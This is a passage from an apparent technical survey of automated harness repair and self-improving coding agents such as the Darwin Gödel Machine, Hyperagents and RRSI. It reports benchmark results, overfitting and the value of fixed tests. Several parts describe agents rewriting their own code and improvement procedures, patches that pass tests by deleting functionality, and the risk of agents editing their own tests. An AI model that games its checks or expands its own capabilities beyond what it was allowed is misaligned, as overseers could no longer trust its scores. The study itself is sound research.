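Lee and colleagues tested how much the traces matter by limiting what the proposer could read. The tasks were to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting materials of a chemical from its structure. The figures are accuracy on the search tasks:

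| Available to the proposer | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and summaries of the runs | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The median harness found with raw traces beat the best one from either restricted search. Summaries barely changed the median, perhaps because a summary must select what matters before anyone knows which part of the harness caused the failure. The comparison covers only one kind of task, and using raw traces takes a lot of resources. In the largest experiment, evaluating one harness could produce 10 million tokens, compared with at most about 26,000 for the earlier methods that Lee and colleagues list.

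On separate test examples, the selected harness scored 48.6 per cent against 40.9 for ACE, the playbook method, and used less than a quarter as much added context. It gained 16 points on criminal charges and 9 on diseases but lost 2 on chemistry. For each question, the harness lists all possible labels, shows one relevant example of each, then places similar examples with different labels side by side. ACE learns what to write in the prompt, whereas this search also changed the procedure that assembles the prompt.

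The results on Terminal-Bench 2 are weaker evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness completed 76.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 74.7 per cent for Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built harness it extends. The difference is only one or two tasks out of 89. The search also used the same 89 tasks as the final test, so the harness may have overfitted to them.

The log of a Terminal-Bench search shows more clearly how the full history helps. The first two candidates each fixed a suspected bug, but both also rewrote the prompt to make the agent clean up after itself. They scored 58.9 and 57.8 per cent, down from a baseline of 64.4. In the third round, the proposer compared the two failures and attributed them to the cleanup prompt they shared, because the cleanup had deleted things the agent still needed. It then tested code fixes with the original prompt, and the score was 63.3, close enough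 to the baseline that the difference could be chance.

Three more changes lowered the score. The seventh candidate left the existing code alone and added one command at the start of each run. The command lists the working directory, installed programming languages and package managers, and the harness puts this list in the first prompt. Agents usually take two to four turns to find this information. This candidate scored higher than all the earlier ones. A system given only the latest failure could not have compared the first two candidates, and might have discarded two reasonable bug fixes along with a bad prompt.

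### The same repairs keep turning up

Although these systems search in different ways, they often arrive at the same few mechanisms:

- A check before stopping. For MiniMax M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, Self-Harness added an instruction to make sure, before submitting a fix, that the agent has changed some code. It also added a helper agent for this check.
- A loop breaker. On Terminal-Bench, the same model's new harness counts tool messages. After 50, it tells the model to stop repeating itself, choose the smallest remaining step and run one test.
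- Recovery from empty turns, in which the model replies without calling a tool. Shah and Kathrotia report that a system called HarnessBank discovered hooks for this. The Meta-Harness log describes a possible cause: markers for the end of a command had leaked into the text the model read, and it got stuck replying without acting. One candidate removed the markers and added code to break the loop.
- Persistent shell state. A change to the list of folders where a shell looks for programs can disappear when the next command opens a new shell. For GLM-5, Self-Harness added an instruction to put new programs in a standard system folder or record their location in a startup file, and then check that they run.

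Some of these repairs are still only written advice, such as the instruction to GLM-5 about startup files. A harness that kept one shell open throughout the run wouldn't depend on the model following that instruction.

The systems may keep adding the same mechanisms partly because they start without them. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, began with a 49-line harness that had a shell tool and a basic loop but no time limits or error recovery. The model that edits this harness also runs on it. Over several rounds, the models added code to shorten long outputs, compress the conversation history, check for completion and review the work independently. Developers have built similar features by hand, and a model may know about them from its training. Their reappearance is good evidence that agents need them, but doesn't show that the model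 inferred the need from the traces.

Xu's acceptance rule checks whether a new version of the harness works as software, but not whether it solves more tasks. The edits must change only the harness and stay under a limit on new lines, and the new version must complete a run with a mock model. After five rounds, the harnesses written by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 5 points higher than the original on held-out tasks. The harness written by GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than 2 points, and the one written by GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the original. Checking each new version's score on validation tasks before accepting it might have prevented that loss.

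The three harnesses that improved ended up scoring within about a point of Claude Code or Codex, the commercial harnesses engineers built for the same kinds of model. HarnessFix likewise raised fairly plain harnesses to at least the level of hand-built ones. There is much less evidence that these methods can improve a harness that is already good. When Meta-Harness started from strong hand-built harnesses, the gain with Opus 4.6 was under 2 points, even on the tasks used for the search.

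## What happens when an agent rewrites its own code?

In Xu's experiment, each model edited the harness it ran on, so a change could affect its next edit as well as its next task. A coding agent that gives itself a better tool for editing files can then use it to change itself further. If such gains build on each other, an agent might keep improving with little human help. Experiments since 2023 have produced large gains this way, mostly from weak starting agents. But some of the gains came from trying many versions and keeping the best, and some would probably have come from any capable model asked to improve a simple harness.

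### Who edits the agent?

Many repair systems keep the editor separate from the agent it edits. Meta-Harness uses Claude Code to rewrite a harness, and Claude Code stays the same however much the harness improves. ADAS also has a fixed editor.

A coding agent can edit its own harness. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) introduced SICA, a system in which the best version so far edits itself to produce the next one. SICA rates versions by their test scores, speed and cost.

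Some systems also let the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to edit its code. That procedure includes how the agent reads old logs, what it remembers from earlier edits and how it decides what to change next. If the agent can't change the procedure, a flaw in it affects every later version.

### An improver that improves itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, tested with GPT-4. The system starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code.

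To do that, it needs a way to score improvers. STOP uses the average score of the solutions an improver produces:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

The sum runs over D, a set of training tasks. Each task has a starting solution *s* and a scoring function *u*. I(u, s, L) is the solution that improver *I* returns using language model *L*. If an improver's solutions to three tasks score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the improver's own score, û, is their average, 0.7. In each round, the current improver searches for a version of itself with a higher û, and the version it returns carries out the next round.

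The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The solution has to predict the correct labels for new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, average performance on new puzzles rose during the first three rounds, but with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral it fell. A weak model can write a worse improver, which is then used to write the next one.

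Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five other tasks without changing it further. It beat the original improver on all five, by margins from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 53.9 points on a logic problem. The model had no access to the training task while rewriting the improver, which may be why the changes were general. One rewritten improver kept the three best solutions found so far, sometimes explored instead of refining them, and stopped after three rounds without progress.

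### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied self-editing to a complete coding agent. The name refers to the Gödel machine in Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses tests instead of proofs. It starts with one agent that can run shell commands and edit files, and stores later versions in an archive. Each round has five steps:

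1. Choose a parent from the archive. A high score improves an agent's chances and having many working children reduces them, but every agent has some chance.
2. Read the logs of the parent's test runs and describe one new feature that might help. People designed this step, and the agent can't change it.
3. Have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the best children also attempt another 140.
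5. Store the child if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

A run of 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model. These scores are now dated, since in a later experiment with the newer GPT-5 mini, the starting agent already solved 53.2 per cent of the full benchmark.

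The useful edits were fairly ordinary. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, so the DGM added tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. It also had the agent attempt a task several times and use another model call to pick the best attempt.

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used to compare versions, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark, probably in part because the search had picked an agent that happened to suit the 50 tasks.

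The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one developed on Polyglot. The revisions also helped when the agent used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the revised one solved 59.5 per cent. These results are plausible because a tool for editing part of a file is useful in most programming work.

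Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler versions of the DGM. In one, the original agent made all the edits, and scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system outscored the two simpler versions on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

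### Good agents can have poor descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, but a high score poorly predicts how good an agent's descendants will be. An edit that helps with one type of task may raise the score at once but lead to no further improvements, while a better way to inspect files may raise the score only after several more edits.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that guided each search with the best results among an agent's descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.285 on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For SICA, it was 0.444 and 0.274, respectively.

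Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its whole family. It estimates a quantity called clade metaproductivity (CMP), where an agent's clade is the agent plus all its descendants:

CMP(a) ≈ passes in C(a) / [passes in C(a) + failures in C(a)]

C(a) is the clade of agent *a*, and each pass or failure is one agent's result on one task. Suppose agent A has two children, B and C, and each of those has two children of its own:

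| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Tests passed by its clade | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 of 10 | 34 of 70 | 0.49 |
| B | A | 6 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 0.40 |
| C | A | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 0.60 |
| D | B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| E | B | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| F | C | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| G | C | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |

HGM ranks C above B as a parent, even though B scored higher, because C's children got better while B's got worse. F and G have the highest estimates, but each estimate is based on only ten tests. HGM therefore chooses by Thompson sampling, as AutoHarness does, so that agents with uncertain estimates still have a chance of being chosen.

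The DGM tests every new agent on a batch of tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine, whereas HGM runs one test at a time and can return to an older agent at any point. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

After Wang and colleagues removed the test results most closely tied to the best result among an agent's descendants, the family-based estimate correlated with that best result at 0.778 and 0.626. Some correlation is unsurprising because related agents share much of their code. The estimate also doesn't help with a new agent, which has no descendants.

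Wang and colleagues then started each system from the same agent and allowed it up to 800 tests. On the SWE-bench sample, SICA ran into repeated errors after 360:

| | SWE-bench Verified sample (per cent) | Polyglot (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | 20.3 |
| SICA | 50.0 | 25.4 |
| DGM | 53.3 | 27.1 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 30.5 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench was two tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance. It more clearly reduced computing time, using 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench compared with 1,231 for the DGM, partly because it edits and tests agents in parallel. In a larger run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. The resulting agent solved 40.1 per cent of a set of tasks that the search hadn't used, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent.

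### Letting the agent change how it improves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) depends on the idea that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing its own code. This wouldn't apply to an agent that handles a shop's refunds, because getting better at refunds wouldn't make it better at editing its code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence in *Hyperagents* by putting two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent also decides what to change, which the fixed second step does in the DGM. Like the DGM, the system keeps an archive and tests each new version.

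On Polyglot, Hyperagents raised the score from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The DGM reached 30.7 per cent from a higher starting point, so the editable improvement procedure brought no clear benefit in coding. The researchers then ran it on two other kinds of task together. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on walking forward, and the final test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. The table shows median scores on test tasks over five runs:

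| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to each domain by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

In paper review, the starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 may come from learning to use the right format. A fairer comparison is with an existing review agent, which scored 0.630. The differences between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM weren't statistically significant, but Hyperagents didn't need a person to rewrite the procedure for each domain.

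Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agent itself had improved. They moved agents from the paper-review and robotics runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and allowed 50 rounds of edits to the task agent but no further changes to the meta agent. With the original versions of both agents, the median gain was 0. Transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring both gave 0.630.

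So the earlier runs had produced a much better editor. Its new features included a record of score changes between versions and a memory for notes about past edits. The memory held a note that a recent change had made the agent accept 94 per cent of papers, with a suggestion to use stricter criteria. Meta-Harness was designed to provide similar information from the start, by giving its proposer the scores and traces of every earlier harness.

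The advantage may mainly be speed. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 0.640 and those started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. They describe their results as useful improvement in limited tests, not as evidence that progress accelerates or continues indefinitely.

### Predicting whether an edit will help

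All these systems except STOP produce a complete new agent before finding out whether it is worse. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) added a forecasting step to Hyperagents. This step, the Improvement Dynamics Model (IDM), is a program that uses a language model to read a proposed edit and the results of earlier edits, then predicts how the new agent will do on each task.

If the predicted average is below the parent's score, the meta agent gets one chance to revise the edit. The forecast distinguishes between failures that need different repairs. The meta agent might shorten a search step if the new agent is expected to produce no answer, or improve the checks if it is expected to produce wrong answers. The system tests the new agent whatever the forecast, so a mistaken forecast can't block a good edit.

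The meta agent also proposes a new version of the forecasting program every five rounds. The system adopts the new version only if it predicts the next five results more accurately than the old one and is no worse at predicting differences in the overall score.

Xie and colleagues compared the systems on 166 held-out Polyglot tasks, using the best agent from each of five runs:

| | Tasks solved | Per cent |
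|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 27 | 16.3 |
| Hyperagents, median run | 36 | 21.7 |
| Hyperagents with forecasts, median run | 49 | 29.5 |

Some of this advantage may come from extra computation. Over 40 rounds, the average of the best score so far was 46 per cent higher with forecasts than without, but only 10.9 per cent higher when both systems had the same token budget. Forecasts did appear to help beyond giving the meta agent a second chance, since a version that revised every edit with a forecast outperformed one that did so without.

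Hyperagents gained about 5 percentage points here, compared with about 18 on the full Polyglot benchmark in its own paper. The experiments differed in test tasks, starting scores and number of rounds (40 and 80), so the results don't contradict each other. But the gap shows that a single reported gain is a poor guide to what the method will achieve in other settings.

### Where do the gains come from?

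Self-editing seems to help. The DGM improved for longer when newer agents made the edits, and the Hyperagents transfer test showed that a meta agent can become a better editor. But the DGM comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a stronger model might edit well enough from the start that improving the editor matters less.

Searching from an archive also helps, because a version that scores badly can still lead to a good one. Both the DGM and Hyperagents did worse without it. In paper review, though, the archive probably helped partly by giving the system more chances to fix the answer format.

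When many versions are tested, the score used to choose the winner will also usually be too high. Suppose 80 agents all have a true success rate of 40 per cent and each takes 60 independent tests. The best would be expected to score about 55 per cent by luck alone. Luck has a smaller effect in practice because agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others, and because the DGM gives its best agents more tests. The remaining error in the winner's score can be measured only by testing it on new tasks.

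In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task tests from the process. In their system, ELITE, an agent reads its own code and proposes several improvements. It builds each one separately, then compares the code and combines the parts that work together. Automatic checks make sure the new agent runs and can call its tools, but no version attempts a benchmark task until the process ends.

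On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, compared with 86.7 for the DGM and 88.3 for HGM. ELITE achieved about nine tenths of HGM's gain in less than a third of the time, without testing any version on a task. *SelfSearch* (2026) also searches without task scores, and has the agent learn from records of its earlier self-edits.

The base model may already contain enough knowledge about good coding agents to identify what a simple harness lacks, as with the features that Xu's models added. If so, much of the gain in these experiments comes from that knowledge, and repeated testing adds the last few points. That may not hold for a mature harness, where the remaining faults are harder to see in the code. Checks still matter, because performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the ones that reject broken versions.

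### What the systems leave fixed

Even the most flexible of these systems can't change everything:

| | STOP | DGM and HGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that makes the edits | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to edit | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parent | Always the latest version | Fixed rule | Fixed rule in the main experiments |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
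| Base model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The version of Hyperagents with forecasts adds an editable forecasting program, but the rules for requesting a revision and accepting a new forecaster stay fixed.

An agent that rewrites its own code may not stop improving soon, even if its base model is fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that diminishing returns follow if the set of patches an agent can reach stays the same. A new tool can enlarge that set. For example, an agent that learns to run a debugger may be able to fix faults in its own code that it couldn't find before.

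Keeping the tests fixed stops an agent from raising its score by editing them, but once a version passes every test, the tests can't show that a later version is better. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which addresses this by making the evaluator harder as the agent improves. Scores from early and late rounds then come from different tests, so measuring progress still requires a separate set of tasks that never changes.

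## Do the repairs work on tasks they were not written for?

A repaired agent is useful only if it also does better on tasks that were not used in the repair. In 2015, researchers in automated program repair learned that ordinary software patches could do very badly by this standard. Many agent repairs raise scores on new tasks from the same benchmark, but gains on other benchmarks are often much smaller, and some experiments found no gain at all.

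### What passing the tests proved in software repair

GenProg's developers reported patches for 55 of 105 defects. Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches and found plausible ones for only 18 of the 55 defects and correct ones for two. Some of the original test scripts checked whether the program exited without an error code, but not whether its output was right.

Most of the plausible patches just removed functionality. To show that deletion alone could produce plausible patches, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that can do nothing else. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, slightly more than GenProg on both counts.

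A patch that removes the faulty feature will pass unless another test needs that feature, much like the web server that survives an attack by ignoring every request. Suppose a shop's agent refunds the same order twice, and a patch removes its refund tool. The double refunds stop, and the agent still passes every task in which a customer only asks a question. The problem would show up only in a task that calls for a legitimate refund.

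In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured overfitting by repairing small student-written programs with one set of tests and scoring the results on an independent set. Programs patched by GenProg passed 68.7 per cent of the independent tests on average, and those patched by TrpAutoRepair, a similar tool, passed 72.1 per cent. If a program had already passed most tests before the repair, the tools were as likely to break an independent test as to fix one. Patches were better when the tests used for repair covered more of the program. The tools did no worse than novice programmers, who also overfitted.

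### Why the winning score is too high

As with self-editing agents, choosing the best of many patches exaggerates the gain, even if no patch contains anything specific to the test tasks. Suppose a search produces 20 patched harnesses, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and tests each one on 20 tasks. The best will score about 71 per cent on average, purely by luck. A researcher who compares this with the starting harness's 50 per cent will report a gain of 21 points that doesn't exist. On 20 new tasks, the winner will average 50 per cent.

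If each result is independent, the expected best score is approximately:

p + m × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the true success rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *m* is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution, where *k* is the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, *m* is about 1.87, so the expected best score is 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.112 = 0.71, or 71 per cent. With 100 tasks instead of 20, it falls to 59 per cent, and with 500, to 54 per cent.

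Zhang and colleagues report that in four of nine Self-Harness comparisons, the relative gain was larger on the second set of tasks than on the set whose failures the model had analysed. The second set also helped select the edits, so this is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears.

Luck only makes a harness look better than it is, but edits that fit particular tasks can make it worse, because they add rules and code that may interfere with other tasks. In early trials without a limit on new code, Xu found that the harness accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks. Xu then capped the number of new lines per round.

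### From new tasks to new benchmarks

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested how far gains carry. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to revise the harness of an agent that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with 120 legal tasks for the search. They then ran the result on 40 new tasks from the same legal benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The scores for the other benchmarks are averages:

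| Harness | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Both kinds of limit (RRSI) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Unrestricted search raised scores by 3.4 points on the tasks used during the search, 2.0 on new legal tasks and only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while more than doubling the agent's token use. The harness had adapted to the legal benchmark rather than just memorising the 120 search tasks, since it also improved on the new legal tasks. Testing only on those new tasks would have shown almost no difference between unrestricted search and RRSI.

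Other methods followed a similar pattern. Meta-Harness gained 3.6 points on the search tasks and about 1 point on the other benchmarks. Of the three remaining methods, one matched the starting harness on the other benchmarks and two scored below it.

RRSI lets the search edit any part of the harness but limits how much it can change at once. The maximum number of separate edits in round *t* of *T* is:

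bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

If the maximum is five edits and the minimum is one, for example, the search could make five edits at the start, three halfway through and one at the end. Early candidates can therefore combine several changes, and having fewer edits in later candidates makes it easier to see which one helped. The proposer also receives a record of earlier edits and their results, so it doesn't keep retrying ideas that failed.

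A candidate then has to pass further checks:

- Before any test run, a model reads the edit and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
- The score must be no lower than the best so far minus δ, a margin for random variation. Xia and colleagues estimate δ by running the unchanged harness repeatedly.
- If the gain is larger than δ, the relative increase in token use must be at most β₀ + β₁ΔS, where ΔS is the gain and the two β values are settings. If β₀ were 5 per cent and β₁ were 10 per cent per point, a gain of 2 points would justify up to 25 per cent more tokens.

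Parts of the harness that bring no measured gain over several rounds go on a list for deletion. This can keep the harness small, but a part that handles a rare emergency might also show no gain in that time.

A model graded the answers on the legal benchmark and at least two of the others, so the harness might have learned a writing style that such graders score highly. Xia and colleagues therefore repeated the test on engineering designs, which simulators grade. The score on a second engineering benchmark rose by 4.3 points, a relative gain of 24 per cent. In coding, the search used Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the score rose from 74.2 to 80.2. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of the search, the score rose from 82.0 to 83.8.

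The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in Xu's experiment scored on average about 12.5 points above the original on five benchmarks that the search had not used. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, and scores on the other four changed little.

### Editing everything at once

Another way to avoid fitting a benchmark is to keep its tasks out of the search. For *ModularRSI*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 tasks from public repositories and other outside sources and screened out those that closely resembled the test benchmarks. They used 120 of them to revise a terminal agent's harness, then ran the revised agent three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

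Their method divides the harness into five modules: the main loop, tool use, the handling of new output, the management of older context, and the check for completion. It compares successful and failed runs of the same task, then revises each module separately from the same starting harness. A final round merges the five and resolves conflicts between them. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran two searches that could edit everything together, with about the same total budget:

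| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (per cent) | Average success | Solved at least once in three runs | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 47.6 | 58.4 | 30.3 |
| All five modules edited together | 44.2 | 61.8 | 24.7 |
| Whole harness edited, no modules | 46.4 | 64.0 | 24.7 |
| Modules edited separately, then merged | 52.4 | 65.2 | 36.0 |

Both joint searches ended with a lower average than the harness they started from, though the drops are small enough that chance could explain them. The other two columns show that the jointly edited agents solved more tasks at least once but fewer tasks every time. The edits seem to have added new abilities while making the agent less reliable. This can happen, in Shah and Kathrotia's example, when a new filter shortens a command's output and removes the error trace that a new check needs to read.

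Revising any one module raised the average to between 49.4 and 50.6 per cent, and merging all five raised it further. The merged harness also improved the scores of two other base models, GLM-5.2 by 2.3 points and MiniMax-2.5 by 3.4. When the search used software engineering tasks instead of terminal tasks, the Terminal-Bench score rose by only 1.9 points, so the method gained more from searching on similar tasks even though it was designed to generalise.

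Checks mattered more than any other component that Wu and colleagues removed. Without them, the score was 48.3 per cent, less than a point above the starting harness's score. The checks test whether the code runs, review the edit for rules that suit only particular tasks, and try the new harness on two tasks.

### A small test of four approaches

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment with the bare 142-line harness compared retries, written rules, an unrestricted rewrite and module edits with a validation gate. The bug fixes came from two Python projects, SymPy and Django. The search could use 12 SymPy tasks for development and 8 for validation. The final test consisted of 20 other SymPy tasks and 20 from Django, a project that the search never saw. The agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and a stronger model wrote the changes:

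| Method | Runs used in the search | SymPy (of 20) | Django (of 20) | Total (of 40) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 114,800 |
| Best of three attempts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 237,600 |
| Written rules only | 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60,500 |
| Unrestricted rewrite | 24 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 451,600 |
| Gated module edits | 100 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 46,700 |

The rewrite replaced all four modules at once, with no validation and no limit on tokens. It raised the maximum number of turns from 12 to 28 but left old file contents and command outputs in the context. As a result, the model had to read more and more text at each turn, and one run used over 2.8 million tokens.

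The gated method revised one module at a time and accepted three of the four edits:

- The context module now shortens outputs more than two turns old and reminds the model of its remaining turns and its edits so far.
- The tool module shows part of a file at a time, trims long outputs and refuses to finish if the agent has changed nothing.
- The checking module requires an actual change, code that compiles and a successful test run after the last edit, except on the final turn.

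The fourth edit would have raised the limit from 12 turns to 18. It improved the development score considerably, but the validation score fell and token use exceeded the method's cap of 110,000 per task, so the gate rejected it.

Shah and Kathrotia's accuracy results don't support their conclusion that gated module edits outperform full rewrites across models and repositories. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rewrite solved one more task overall and two more on Django, differences that chance could easily produce. When they moved the finished harnesses to a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, without further edits, the gated version solved 15 tasks and the rewrite 12, which is also too small a difference to establish which is better.

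The cost difference is much clearer, nearly tenfold with the first model and over fourfold with the second. But the gated method had a token cap and the rewrite had none, so some of the saving may come from the cap rather than from editing modules separately. The gated method also used about four times as many runs in its search. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of runs and the same cap, and would repeat each search several times, because a repeat of the rewrite search might not raise the turn limit to 28.

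The experiment shows that either kind of code change can rescue a very weak harness, on a new project as well as a familiar one. Written rules and two extra attempts both failed to do so because the agent kept filling its context with the same large files.

### Would retries have done as well?

Retries are more useful when the starting harness already works. A search for a better harness may run the agent on each task many times, and anyone willing to pay for that could simply let the agent try each task several times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared these uses of computation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, allowing five attempts or five rounds of revision for each task. The figures average the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

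| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness revised separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In the first column, the agent had to choose among its own answers or rely on its latest revision. In the second, it could see test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. Revising one harness for all tasks did worse than retries in both columns. A single attempt with the best revised harness succeeded 69.7 per cent of the time, about 2 points above the starting harness. Most of the rise from 67.6 to 79.0 per cent therefore came from having five attempts.

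This comparison leaves out two limits of retries. A shop's agent can't issue five different refunds and then keep the correct one. Retries also require extra runs on every future task, while one search for a better harness can benefit thousands of tasks.

That second advantage depends on the harness helping with future tasks, which it didn't do on average in a test by Wang and colleagues. They repeated the search with 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose a harness and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2 per cent both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

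With 34 test tasks and two runs per model, the experiment could easily have missed a true gain of a few points. It also tested only one search method, AHE, for a few rounds and without the component that looks for ideas outside the benchmark. Other searches have done better on this kind of task. Xu's three successful harnesses all made their largest gains on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Wu and colleagues improved the Terminal-Bench 2.0 score without using its tasks. Ding and colleagues' earlier study also found that extra computing accounted for only a small part of the gains on search tasks. So retries don't explain every reported improvement, but a study can't measure how much its own method adds without comparing it with retries.

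Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a capable model with a shell can already solve most of the tasks it will ever solve. They found much larger gains in long games, where the agent has to learn unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback as it plays. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness designed for such games. Letting the agent keep notes raised the score to 59.3, and letting it also write its own tools and procedures raised it to 77.5. The corresponding scores for GPT-5.6 Terra were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. One tool the agents wrote compared successive frames of a game to show what had changed.

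In a second set of games, which included running a transport company and exploring dungeons, revisions to vendors' own coding harnesses raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. In both experiments, the agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing, and nobody tested the revised harness on another game. The results support revising a harness during one long task, but they don't show whether the revisions would help on later tasks.

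### Which models gain from a repair

A repair written for one model may also do less for another. Xia and colleagues moved a coding harness from Gemini 3.5 Flash to the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It had raised the first model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 64.6 to 78.7, but it raised the second's only from 11.2 to 14.6. HarnessFix's GAIA repairs did carry over to four other models, but they mostly fixed file handling, which any model needs.

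Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the model that writes a revision from the model that uses it. The revisions were mainly skills, which are files of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. Each agent worked through a stream of tasks, and its score on a task counted before the system learned from that task. The table shows each model's starting score on SWE-bench Verified and its gain on three benchmarks, the second of which tests tool use and the third the use of skills:

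| Agent's base model | SWE-bench score before | SWE-bench gain | MCP-Atlas gain | SkillsBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
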